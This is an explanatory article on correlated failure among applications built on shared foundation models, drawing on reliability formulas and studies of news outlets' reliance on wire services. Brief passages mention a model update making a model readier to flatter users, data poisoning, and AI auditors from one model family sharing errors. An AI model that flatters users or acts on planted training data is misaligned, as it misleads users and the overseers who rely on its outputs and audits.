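# Correlated failure when many applications rely on a few foundation models

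## What does it mean for many applications to fail together?

Correlated failure occurs when several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Training a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes immense amounts of data and computation, while adapting an existing one usually takes far less, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Many companies therefore build products by adapting a model that someone else trained. A fault in that model can then appear in many products at once, including products whose makers have never dealt with each other.

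Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as a base for other things, and because a badly made base endangers whatever stands on it. An application is a product or service built on a foundation model by writing instructions for it (prompting), supplying it with extra data, or training it further (fine-tuning).

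One example is Copilot, a GitHub tool that proposes the next lines of code as a programmer types. In 2021, these proposals came from Codex, a model made by OpenAI. If Codex had tended to propose an insecure way of storing passwords, Copilot's users would have been exposed to that tendency, and so would the users of any other tool built on Codex.

News organisations have worked in a similar way for much longer. A wire service gathers reports and sells them to newspapers, websites and broadcasters, which can publish them unchanged. The Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse are the three global wire services. In both trades, "upstream" means the shared source (the wire service or the model), and "downstream" means whatever builds on it (the outlet or the application).

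### Ten applications, each wrong one time in twenty

Suppose ten companies each sell an application for answering customers' questions, and each application gets 5% of questions wrong. If all ten are asked the same question, the expected number of wrong answers is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, whether or not the applications have anything in common. But the chance that all ten are wrong depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the applications share every error, as they would if all ten passed on one model's answer, it is 1 in 20.

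If each application has an error rate of 5%, testing them one by one can't show whether they fail on the same questions or different ones. That shows only when someone puts the same questions to several applications and compares the results. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of shared failure for systems that judge people. It is the rate at which one person gets a bad outcome from every system, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Two applications that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong on 1 question in 400 if their errors were independent. If they share every error, they are both wrong on 1 in 20, and the measure is 20.

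Sharing in this example leaves the total number of errors unchanged but concentrates them on fewer questions. At least one of the ten applications is wrong on about 40% of questions if they are independent, compared with 5% if they share everything. Whether this does any harm depends on how people use the answers. A shopkeeper who uses only one application is no worse off. Someone who asks a second application to check the first learns nothing from the check, since the second is wrong whenever the first is. Institutions can also be harmed if they have enough staff to repair scattered mistakes but not ten on the same day.

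### Putting a number on what systems share

Real applications presumably fall somewhere between full independence and full sharing, and two simple formulas describe the middle ground. One converts a group of correlated systems into an equivalent number of independent ones. Give each application a mark of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each mark then has a variance (a measure of spread) of p(1 − p), where p is the error rate; for p = 0.05 that is 0.0475. Let r be the correlation between the marks of any two applications, with 0 for independence and 1 for applications that always err together. Adding up the variances and the covariances, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does in a short derivation, gives the variance of the average mark across n applications:

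p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With independent applications the bracket would equal 1. The effective number is the number of independent applications whose average would vary by the same amount:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten applications with r = 0.5, the formula gives 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent applications. A hundred such applications count as 1.98, and the count can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this limit to AI systems that audit other AI systems. At that correlation, any number of auditors amounts to at most two independent opinions. The formula comes from survey sampling, and researchers now use it on real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine counted as about 2.2. The formula assumes that every pair of systems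 is equally correlated, and r is measured on one set of questions and may differ on another.

The effective number shows how much a person gains by averaging or polling several systems. It does not give the chance that they all fail. For that, reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment such as pumps and sensors breaks down, have long used the common-cause or beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces to Fleming. The model splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction b has a shared cause that takes down the whole group, and the rest strike one component at a time:

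p = (1 − b)p + bp

The probability that all the components fail together is then about bp, ignoring the remote chance that ten separate failures coincide. If half of the ten applications' errors are shared, all ten are wrong on 2.5% of questions, or 1 in 40. The table applies both formulas to the ten applications at four values of b.

| Fraction of errors shared (b) | Expected number wrong | At least one wrong | All ten wrong | Effective number |
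|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 37% | 1 in 200 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 1 in 40 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 |

(The effective number at b = 0.5 is 1.9 and not 1.8 because, in this model, the correlation r comes out slightly below b.)

In the row for b = 0.1, ten applications share a tenth of their errors. They still count as more than five independent applications, but the chance that all ten are wrong is about 50 billion times what it would be if their errors were independent. This small shared fraction accounts for practically every case in which all ten fail. Adding more applications on the same model cannot bring the chance that they are all wrong below bp.

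Engineers have rough estimates of b for ordinary equipment. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that yields values between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic units and between 1% and 10% for its sensors. There are no comparably established estimates for AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander set b at 0.90 for an AI auditor from the same model family as the system under audit, and they present this value as an assumption.

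The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause makes either the whole group fail or none of it. A fault in a foundation model might well reach only seven applications out of ten because the other three happen to filter it out. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, nuclear plant operators have mostly moved to a more general version that allows for partial failures, though the beta factor is still useful where data are scarce. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system, all with the same dependence between any two components. In the most stressed scenario, the average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. Knowing how often pairs of applications err together is therefore not enough to predict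 the size of the largest joint failure.

Neither formula identifies the cause of a joint failure. Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which is why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which is why several items were exposed to the same cause. If a wire reporter mishears a casualty figure and forty newspapers print it, the mishearing is the root cause and their shared subscription to the wire service is the coupling factor. For applications, the obvious coupling factor is a shared model. But *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the beta factor to AI agents, points out that agents built on different models typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. Some joint failures also occur without any coupling factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently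 to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed such results to some inputs being hard for everybody. A correlation between two applications' failures therefore doesn't prove that a shared model caused it.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Much of the research on this subject uses the term "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses it for a state "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm", and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field planted with one crop. Computer security researchers borrowed the analogy for networks of identical machines, and the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale applied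 it to credit scoring, where lenders' methods had converged and then failed together when economic conditions changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without such a shock.

*Picking on the Same Person* later widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that are built similarly, for instance because they share training data or a foundation model. This wider definition is the relevant one for applications, because two companies seldom deploy exactly the same product. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging monoculture by a quick comparison with crops. They conclude, mainly from the case of hiring, that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

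### What a model can pass on

Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. There are at least four kinds of fault.

The simplest kind of shared failure is a mistake. Suppose a model has the wrong maximum dose for some medicine. A pharmacy's chat assistant and a hospital's note-taking tool could both repeat it, and anyone could show the error by checking the right reference book. A bias is harder to catch because it is a pattern across many outputs. For example, a model might score applicants from one region slightly lower than equally good applicants from elsewhere, without any one score looking odd. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues warned that all AI systems might inherit the biases of a few foundation models.

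Applications can also inherit value drift, a shift over time in what a model favours, encourages or treats as acceptable. If a developer's update made a model readier to flatter its users, tutoring tools and companion apps built on it could all become more flattering in the same week, and their makers might not know why. Finally, applications can lose service together. When a model goes offline, every application that calls it and has no substitute stops working. A developer that starts to compete with its own customers may also have an incentive to deny them access. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists this risk alongside inherited errors, inherited biases and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Depending on the examples, poisoning could cause a mistake, a bias or a change of values.

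The ten-application arithmetic fits mistakes best, because a mistake is either present or absent. It also fits outages, where b is close to 1 for applications without a backup. To apply it to a bias or a change of values, someone must first decide what counts as a failure, and people may reasonably disagree.

Errors are hard to trace from a model into an application. The maker of an application may not disclose which model it uses, the developer may change the model without notice, and the model writes new text for each request, so there is no fixed original to check against. News offers a useful comparison because the original text is on record. A researcher can find a wire report in the newspapers that ran it, see which words the editors changed, and check whether they kept an error and later ran the correction. The comparison is limited because a newspaper receives one finished text, while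 an application uses a model that responds differently to each input. Evidence from news is therefore more useful for studying how much downstream users alter what they receive, and whether they catch its errors, than for predicting which errors a model will make.

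## How much news comes from a single wire service?

In 2014, the Dutch national news agency, Algemeen Nederlands Persbureau (ANP), supplied most of the text in about two thirds of the articles on four large Dutch news sites. Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) calculated this in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* by comparing a year of Dutch news with everything ANP sent out that year. For printed newspapers, they found 23%. Estimates like these depend heavily on how researchers decide that one text comes from another.

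Researchers compare the texts of news stories to measure reliance on agencies, because credit lines and archives can both be misleading. Outlets often leave the agency's name off. Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues (2018) report in *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* that Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) studied five British newspapers and found that only 1% of articles named an agency as a source, though more than half of the news could be traced to one. For licensing reasons, the LexisNexis news database lists a US agency story only once, however many newspapers printed it.

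### Matching an article to agency copy

A computer program first turns each text into a list of words, without punctuation or very common words such as "the". It then gives each remaining word a weight, which in its basic form is:

weight = (number of times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 articles, a place name that occurs in 10 of them gets about ten times the weight of a word that occurs in 5,000. Rare words count for more because two articles that share them are more likely to be about the same thing.

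The program then compares two lists by their cosine similarity. It multiplies the two weights of each word the texts share, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts with the same words in the same proportions. Suppose an agency item's list is "Groningen" (3), "earthquake" (2) and "minister" (1), and a newspaper article's list is "Groningen" (3), "earthquake" (2) and "compensation" (2). The shared words give 9 + 4 = 13, the lengths are √14 and √17, and the similarity is 13 / 15.4, or 0.84. An article about the budget that shared only the word "minister" would score below 0.1.

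Boumans and colleagues chose 0.65 as the minimum score after checking hundreds of pairs by hand, because most of the content was identical above that level. They also required the agency item to have appeared on the same day as the article or up to two days earlier. They consider their figures conservative because an article that borrows a single paragraph from ANP will usually fall below the threshold.

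Welbers and colleagues studied political news in five Dutch newspapers, using and testing two similarity thresholds. Their program compared only the nouns and names in the headline and first five sentences. A human coder who had not seen the similarity scores read six samples of 75 pairs and judged whether each pair covered the same event and whether one text copied the other. The best threshold was 0.4 for "same event" and 0.7 for "partial copy". The program's matches also agreed closely with the credits on the website of the newspaper *Trouw*, which credited ANP in 66% of its articles.

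The choice of threshold can change the estimate severalfold. In the same set of political articles from the printed papers, scored by the same program, ANP had already covered the event in about 31% of articles, but only about 9% were likely copies or rewrites of ANP text.

### Two measures of dependence

Boumans and colleagues calculate an "agenda-setting ratio", which is the share of an outlet's articles on a given day that match agency copy. If a newspaper runs 40 articles and 10 match, the ratio is 0.25. A matched article counts in full, whether the outlet reprinted the agency's text or rewrote much of it.

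To see how much the outlet rewrote, they use a "churnalism index". Churnalism is a critics' word for journalism that recycles press releases and agency copy with little or no checking. The index starts from the edit distance between two texts, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Taken alone, this distance would make a journalist who only shortened an agency story look hard-working, since every cut is a deletion. The index therefore subtracts the difference in length:

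index = 1 − [edit distance − (agency length − article length)] / article length

Take an agency text of 200 words, an article of 120 words and an edit distance of 92, counted in words. Shortening the text accounts for 80 of the edits. The other 12 are changes to what remained, and they amount to a tenth of the article:

1 − (92 − 80) / 120 = 0.9

If the journalist had only made cuts, the index would be 1. Boumans and colleagues checked by hand and found that two texts with an index above 0.7 were nearly identical. The index measures the number of edits, not their importance, so changing "injured" to "killed" counts as one changed word, just as changing "big" to "large" does.

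### Print and online news in the Netherlands

Boumans and colleagues applied both measures to 247,161 articles and 119,452 ANP items (about 327 items a day). The articles came from the print and online editions of *de Volkskrant* (a quality paper), *De Telegraaf* (a popular one) and *Metro* (a free one), and from Nu.nl, the country's largest online-only news site. They left out opinion, lifestyle, show business, weather and regional news, and had only the articles outside the paywall for two of the newspaper sites. These exclusions probably raise the agency's share, since outlets are more likely to write such pieces themselves.

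Of the articles, 48.4% matched ANP copy. The average share was 68% online and 23% in print, with Nu.nl highest at 75%. Print newspapers varied widely, with 12% at *De Telegraaf*, 16% at *de Volkskrant* and 48% at *Metro*. Online editions also changed the copy less. Their churnalism index averaged 0.87, compared with 0.74 in print. An index of 0.87 typically means that someone shortened the agency text and rephrased a word or two at most.

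Boumans and colleagues found that websites credited the agency, ANP, more often than print editions did, contrary to their expectations. *De Volkskrant* credited ANP in 95% of its agency-based articles online and 70% in print, and Nu.nl did so in 96%. *De Telegraaf* never credited ANP in either edition, so its readers could not tell which stories came from an agency.

The paper reports that 41% of ANP's items led to at least one article anywhere, but that 58% reached at least one news site. These figures are inconsistent, because the second can't be larger than the first. The ratios for individual outlets don't depend on either figure.

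Welbers and colleagues found a similar gap between print and online in political news from the first half of 2013. At the four newspapers that subscribed to ANP, between 50% and 75% of the online political articles were full or partial copies of ANP stories. The median delay after ANP published was 14 minutes for articles on the same event and 12 minutes for partial copies, which left little time to check a story. About 85% of the copies appeared within an hour.

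Money and speed are the usual explanations for the gap. Dutch newspaper sites were free at the time and funded by advertising, which made cheap copy attractive. Websites can also publish at any hour, while a printed paper has one deadline a day. Welbers and colleagues suggest that printed papers compete partly by differing from each other, while websites compete to be first.

### Other countries and later years

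In Britain, Lewis, Williams and Franklin found that 30% of newspaper items depended wholly on agency copy and another 19% derived strongly from it. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, later obtained a lower figure with a different method. He collected about 160,000 articles published by leading British and American news sites in one month of 2017 and searched them for runs of seven consecutive words that also appeared in the copy of four wire services. About 27% of the text came from the wires and 70% was original. Most articles that relied heavily on wire copy credited the source. Three quarters of the articles that did not credit a wire contained 1% wire text or less.

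Nicholls's results differ from the Dutch ones partly because Boumans and colleagues count a whole article as agency-based once it passes the threshold, while he counts only the matching words. He suspects that the countries differ too. His figure also combines four competing wire services, so the share of any one of them must be smaller. In 2017, his sites credited agencies much more often than the British newspapers that Lewis, Williams and Franklin had studied. Newspapers may have improved in the meantime, or websites may credit agencies more readily, as they did in the Netherlands.

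Cagé, Hervé and Viaud measured how much French online news was copied from any source in *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017). They gathered 2.5 million documents that 86 news outlets and the agency Reuters published online in 2013, sorted them into 25,215 news events, and looked for passages that had already appeared in an earlier document on the same event. Only 32.6% of the content was original, and 73% of the articles contained some text from another outlet or an agency. When they set agency copy aside, the average share of an article that came from elsewhere was 16%, which suggests that agencies were the main source of copied text. On average, six outlets reused an agency's dispatch.

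These French figures cover only widely reported events, those with more than ten documents. Two thirds of everything published fell outside those events, including much local news and many one-off reports, so French online news as a whole was presumably more than 32.6% original. On the other hand, Cagé and colleagues' program detects only exact copying, so it misses paraphrase.

An earlier draft by Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2016) reports that when Agence France-Presse (AFP) was first with a story, the second outlet covered it within 10 minutes in half of the cases and within one second in a tenth of them. Some sites had automated the posting of AFP stories of their choosing.

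German local radio stations use a similar arrangement, in which their websites take ready-made stories directly from the agency dpa. Meißner, Vogler and colleagues (2024), in *Kritische Infrastruktur für den Journalismus?*, examined 4,150 items that 12 outlets available in North Rhine-Westphalia published during one week of October 2021. On the radio stations' websites, 75.6% of items carried an agency label, compared with 36.2% at regional newspapers and 12.8% at the one national newspaper in the sample. Across all 12 outlets, 29.0% of items carried an agency label, and dpa accounted for 87.2% of the labelled items.

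Those figures rely on the outlets' own labels, and a quarter of the items had none. Meißner and colleagues therefore also compared the articles with the text of 242 items from a selective dpa service. They found probable matches in 5.4% of the articles that outlets had labelled as their own staff's work. Outlets' contracts with the agencies usually allow them to leave the agency label off.

The most recent study comes from Latvia, where LETA has been the only national news agency since 2018. In *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat*, Šķestere (2025) compared LETA copy with 1,318 online articles about a reform that merged the country's municipalities. She found that 47% of the articles matched LETA copy and 37% were nearly verbatim. At the site apollo.lv, about 75% matched. The public broadcaster's articles had the least in common with LETA's text. Šķestere used a threshold of 0.5, lower than the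 0.65 in the main Dutch study. The study also covered only one reform, and its long series of official announcements may have been better suited to agency coverage than most news is.

| Study | News examined | What counts as agency copy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boumans and colleagues | Dutch, 2014 | article mostly matches an ANP item | 68% online, 23% print |
| Welbers and colleagues | Dutch politics, 2013 for online; 1996, 2008 and 2013 for print | article partly copies an ANP item | 50–75% online, about 9% print |
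| Nicholls | British and American sites, 2017 | words that also appear in four wires | 27% of text |
| Meißner and colleagues | German, 2021 | outlet's own label, any agency | 29% |
| Šķestere | Latvian sites, one reform, 2019–2020 | article matches a LETA item | 47% |

The shares in the table measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Latvia, some outlets take about three quarters of their articles from an agency, while others in the same market take very little. Swiss outlets also use more agency material online than in print. Meißner and colleagues report that Häuptli and Vogler found it in 31% of online items and 18% of printed ones in 2016 and 2017.

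The evidence that dependence keeps growing is weaker. ANP's influence on political news in Dutch printed papers rose between 1996 and 2008, then levelled off or fell. Cazzamatta, cited by Meißner and colleagues, found that the agencies' share of German newspapers' foreign coverage dropped from 21% in 2000 to 8% in 2014, perhaps because reporters could find free sources on the internet.

### When two outlets share a source

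Two texts can match even if neither came from the other. If a ministry sends the same press release to ANP and to a newspaper, and both print most of it, the program will report that the newspaper used ANP. Texts may also match because two reporters wrote down the same quotations at a press conference. Hard questions cause a similar problem when people compare AI models.

Boumans and colleagues reply that they count only agency items published before the article, but this is weak evidence, since agencies are usually faster and would publish first even if the newspaper had worked alone. They also cite research showing that journalists generally rework press releases before publishing them. Their best evidence comes from a companion study by Boumans of the same Dutch outlets, which found that only three of 19,985 newspaper articles about organisations, and one of 6,147 agency articles, reproduced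 a press release from the organisation concerned. If newspapers and agencies so rarely reprint press releases, shared press releases can hardly explain why thousands of articles are nearly identical to ANP's.

Looser matches are weaker evidence that a newspaper relied on ANP, because a shared press release could explain some of the cases in which both covered the same event in different words. According to Nicholls, the same companion study traced about 10% of newspaper articles, and a slightly higher share of ANP's, to a press release in some form.

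To separate the possible sources, Nicholls collected about 24,600 press releases from the distributor PR Newswire in addition to the wire copy, and marked every quoted passage. Quotations made up 1.4% of the text in the articles he studied, unexplained overlap between outlets 1.1%, and press release material 0.05%. He trusts the wire figure but not the press release figure, because public relations firms now email much of their material privately to journalists, and researchers can't collect it.

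The Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* gave up its ANP subscription in 2010 and could no longer print the agency's text, which created something close to a natural experiment. Welbers and colleagues found that near-copies in *NRC* had fallen sharply by 2013, as they should if the 0.7 threshold detects real copying. The few that remained were mostly short articles with the same quotations from politicians. But ANP had still been the first to report many of the events that *NRC* covered. Some of this overlap must be coincidence. *NRC* could also have picked up ANP's news second-hand, because it is an afternoon paper that can read the morning ones, and Dutch law allows news organisations to reuse each other's facts. The experiment therefore can't show how much two truly independent newsrooms would overlap.

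Even when an article's text certainly matches agency copy, the story may have originated elsewhere. In October 2013, *Le Monde* revealed that the US National Security Agency had collected records of millions of French phone calls. The newspaper had given AFP the story in advance. Cagé and colleagues show that AFP's second dispatch, out within a minute, took 75% of its text from *Le Monde*. Half an hour later, a radio station's website ran an article that was 81% AFP copy, although the reporting was *Le Monde*'s.

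In Latvia, the news agency LETA often draws on press releases. Šķestere found that about a quarter of its items on the municipal reform matched a press release, though she found literal copying in only about 3%. *Who Makes the News?*, an older study of LETA's national news by Kruks, Veidemanis and colleagues, found text from government and corporate press releases in 43% of stories. A false statement in such a release could reach many outlets through LETA even if the agency made no mistake of its own.

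Nobody has yet established how many of these stories the outlets would have run if the agency had ignored them. Welbers and colleagues conclude that published texts alone are not enough to determine this. There is strong evidence that websites reprint agency text on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that an agency determines which events its subscribers cover, because important events attract coverage from everyone.

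### Why heavy use need not make outlets alike

Two newspapers can each take a third of their stories from the same agency and still have few stories in common. Suppose the agency sends out 300 stories and each paper prints 30 of them. The papers would share three on average if both chose at random, but all 30 if both took the agency's top 30.

Welbers and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of ANP items used by one newspaper that another also used. It was below 30% for most pairs of printed papers, and the highest was 42%. Online, it exceeded 90% among *Algemeen Dagblad*, *de Volkskrant* and *Trouw*. Those three papers had the same owner, which had set up a central editorial board in 2011 to manage general news for their websites. Much of the online overlap therefore came from one group of editors, and separately owned sites subscribing to ANP might have overlapped less.

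A news agency can also narrow the selection of news before an outlet's own editors see it. Meißner and colleagues traced 242 items from a dpa service that offers a selection of the agency's most important news. These items were probably the source for 15.9% of everything the 12 German outlets published that week, and for 40.5% of what appeared on the local radio sites.

An outlet can rely heavily on a wire service and still edit its copy. Nu.nl took most of its articles from ANP, a larger share than any other Dutch outlet in the 2014 data, but it rewrote them more than the other websites did. Its churnalism index was 0.72, slightly below the average for printed papers. At the Latvian site tvnet.lv, 73% of the articles on the reform matched LETA's copy. The editor-in-chief told Šķestere that staff edit most agency stories that reach the front page but publish less important ones without corrections.

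## How do a wire service's errors and wording reach readers?

An outlet that publishes agency copy unedited also publishes the agency's mistakes. When the agency corrects a story, someone at the outlet usually has to correct the outlet's version too, and often nobody does. Most of the evidence on this concerns the Associated Press (AP).

### Corrections that stop at the agency

A reporter writing for Poynter (2018), a US journalism nonprofit, counted 149 corrections on AP's website issued between 20 January and 19 February 2018. AP publishes about 2,000 stories a day, so it corrected roughly one story in 400. For more than half of the 149, the reporter found the uncorrected version still online elsewhere, including on the sites of CBS News and the *Chicago Tribune*.

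One journalist made this count for a single month, and it counts each story once, however many outlets ran it. A story that a hundred outlets ran and 99 corrected would still be among those with an uncorrected version online, so the count can't show what share of readers saw the wrong text. It also leaves out any mistake that AP never noticed or never admitted, so the agency's true error rate must be higher than one in 400.

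In July 2017, AP reported that attackers had beaten a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death, but he had survived. AP corrected the story after six days. A Poynter reporter later found the uncorrected version on nine other news sites, including those of *The Seattle Times*, ABC News and Fox News.

Errors persist in subscribers' copies after AP corrects them, mostly for technical reasons. Subscribers paste AP's text into their own publishing systems so they can shorten it and fit it to their house style. The pasted copy isn't linked to the original, so a correction on AP's site doesn't update it. John Daniszewski, AP's editor for standards, told Poynter that the agency must issue corrections promptly and that outlets are responsible for passing them on. Subscribers and readers also have no standard way to report a suspected mistake to the agency, so an editor who spots one may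 fix it locally while every other outlet keeps it.

A story can stay up on other sites after a wire service withdraws it. In 2013, Reuters published a story about an Eritrean Olympian whose relative had supposedly been kidnapped for a $44,000 ransom. The story was based only on a tweet from an unverified account. Reuters took it down when a Poynter reporter asked about it, but a copy stayed up on a Yahoo site.

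Outlets may also ignore a correction because the story is no longer news. In February 2013, AP corrected its stories about Manti Te'o, a college football player whose dead girlfriend had turned out to be a hoax. A quick search by Poynter (2013) found the correction at only two outlets and Yahoo News, though Poynter warned that the search was not definitive. Most people following the story already knew the truth by then, but AP's standards editor was thinking of people who would look up the old articles years later.

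### Printing presses and automatic feeds

A wire service's correction can come after newspapers have started printing the error. On 17 April 2013, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing, AP wrongly reported that the authorities had detained a suspect. *The Wenatchee World*, a newspaper in Washington state, ran the report under the headline "Bomb suspect in custody". According to Beaujon (2013), its editor told readers that the presses had been running for almost half an hour when AP corrected the report. The paper delivered thousands of copies with the false headline.

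Other outlets publish agency stories without anyone reading them first. In August 2012, AP accidentally sent out a test story in which the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) beat Oregon 21–20 at football. Tierney (2012) noted in *UCLA Football* that the season had not begun, and the two teams were not due to meet. In *Fake AP Story 'Inadvertently' Published, News Sites Remove Sports Story*, iMediaEthics cites the sports site Deadspin, which explained that most newspapers and television stations publish AP stories automatically. A search for the headline gave more than 900 results, but the number of outlets was probably lower because one site can produce several results.

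*The New York Times* and the *Huffington Post* then replaced the story with a note, while the *Kansas City Star* appears to have deleted it without one. *The Washington Post* still had the story online when iMediaEthics checked.

Automatic feeds may also be able to spread retractions. In October 2025, AP withdrew its account of a game between Lincoln of California and Mississippi Valley State because all the details came from a different game. The website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, carries AP's *STORY REMOVED* (2025) where readers would otherwise find the false account. If the feed replaced the story, no editor at the station had to notice the error. One page isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and the repairs after the UCLA story were uneven even though automation had spread it.

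### A larger study, of press releases

Few studies have systematically examined how agency errors spread. More data exist on a similar case, the press releases that universities send to journalists about medical research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with both the original research papers and the resulting news, which let them see where an exaggeration first appeared. The trade magazine *Lab Manager* reports that 40% of the releases contained exaggerated advice, and that 58% of the news stories based on those releases did too.

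The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine gives an odds ratio of 6.5, meaning that the odds of exaggerated news were 6.5 times as high when the press release exaggerated. The odds in that case were 58 to 42, or 1.38. Dividing by 6.5 gives odds of 0.21, so about 18% of stories exaggerated when the release did not. Some of this difference may come from the research itself, since press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. About four in ten stories did not repeat a release's exaggerated advice, so journalists sometimes removed the exaggeration or left the advice out.

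### AP drops "illegal immigrant"

The best causal evidence concerns wording. In April 2013, AP abruptly banned the term "illegal immigrant" from its copy, after previously recommending it for people living in the United States without legal authorisation. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), the economist Milena Djourelova used the ban to test whether a change in the agency's wording reaches outlets and then alters their readers' opinions.

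She first checked how the ban had changed AP's own dispatches. The phrase almost vanished, mostly because AP's writers stopped mentioning legal status at all, according to *The power of word choice* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. AP still wrote about immigration as often as before, and the rest of its language became neither more favourable to immigrants nor closer to either party's vocabulary.

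Djourelova then measured each outlet's reliance on AP before the ban as the number of AP stories per 1,000 of its articles that mentioned immigrants. She counted an article as AP's if it credited the agency or if more than half of its opening text matched a dispatch from the previous day. She left out same-day dispatches because AP also redistributes its members' reporting, so AP could have taken the text from the outlet. Even when the opening was almost identical to AP's, no more than 60% of articles credited the agency.

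Her method is a difference-in-differences comparison. If the phrase's share fell by 15 percentage points at newspapers that used AP and by 8 points at newspapers that didn't, the extra 7 points would be the estimated effect of the ban. Whatever affected both groups equally cancels out. In its fuller form, the calculation is:

share = outlet effect + month effect + β × (1 after the ban, 0 before) × reliance

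"Share" is the percentage of an outlet's articles mentioning immigrants that contain "illegal immigrant". The outlet effect accounts for lasting differences between outlets, the month effect accounts for changes common to all of them, and β is the additional change for each unit of reliance. Reliance is put on a scale similar to a logarithm, so its value at 100 AP stories per 1,000 is much less than ten times its value at 10.

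### How far the phrase fell

The published study's *Online Appendix* (Djourelova, 2023) reports that outlets with above-median reliance on AP cut their use of the phrase by 7.2 percentage points more than other outlets did. The comparison covers 2,385 print and online outlets, most of which had no detectable AP copy about immigrants before the ban. Among 853 daily printed newspapers, the difference was 4.5 points. Before the ban, the phrase appeared in an average of 24.7% of articles mentioning immigrants, so 7.2 points is a relative fall of about 29%. That is close to the 28% in an earlier version, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020), although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

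The phrase "illegal immigrant" also became rarer at outlets that didn't use AP copy. Its average share across all outlets fell by about 11 points to 13.5% after the ban. Other large news organisations were reducing or banning the phrase at about the same time. Many newsrooms also follow AP's style guide in their own writing, and Djourelova's comparison would not capture that influence wherever it was equally strong at outlets that took little AP copy. But in June 2013 "illegal immigrant" was still newspapers' most common phrase for this group, according to the Pew Research Center's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' 'unauthorized'* (2013).

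Djourelova estimated the extra fall separately for AP's stories and for everything else an outlet published. AP's stories accounted for about three quarters of it across all outlets and nearly all of it at printed newspapers. Reporters at those newspapers hardly changed their own wording in response to AP's copy. Editors mostly kept AP's new wording, much as Dutch websites kept most of ANP's text.

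An outlet's politics made some difference. Djourelova divided 358 outlets into four groups by political leaning. The table shows the change in the phrase's share, in percentage points, each time reliance on AP is multiplied by about 2.7.

| Outlet's leaning | All articles | Articles from AP | Outlet's other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest left | −2.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Second group | −1.1 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
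| Third group | −0.5 | −1.8 | +1.2 |
| Furthest right | −1.6 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

The phrase declined in AP's stories at outlets of every leaning, including the most conservative, so there is little sign that editors put it back. The outlets furthest to the left seem to have dropped it from their own articles too, while those in the third group may have used it more. The individual figures in the last column are too uncertain to rely on. The American Economic Association's summary describes the overall decline as more notable at left-leaning outlets, but the decline in the group furthest to the right was nearly as large as in the group furthest to the left, and the difference is within the margin of error.

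### How far readers' opinions moved

To find out whether readers' views changed, Djourelova used a large election survey that had asked Americans about immigration policy before and after the ban. She compared about 192,000 respondents in 2,143 counties according to how heavily their local newspapers had relied on AP. About 55% of people favoured more border security. After the ban, support was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of reliance on AP (a typical difference between counties), which is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

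Several checks suggest that the ban caused this change. In the surveys before the ban, counties with high and low exposure had not been drifting apart. A clear difference appeared in 2014 and remained in 2017. Exposure had no detectable effect on how people voted or on their opinions about nine other matters, including abortion and gay marriage. Newspaper circulation did not change either, so readers had apparently not switched papers because of the new wording.

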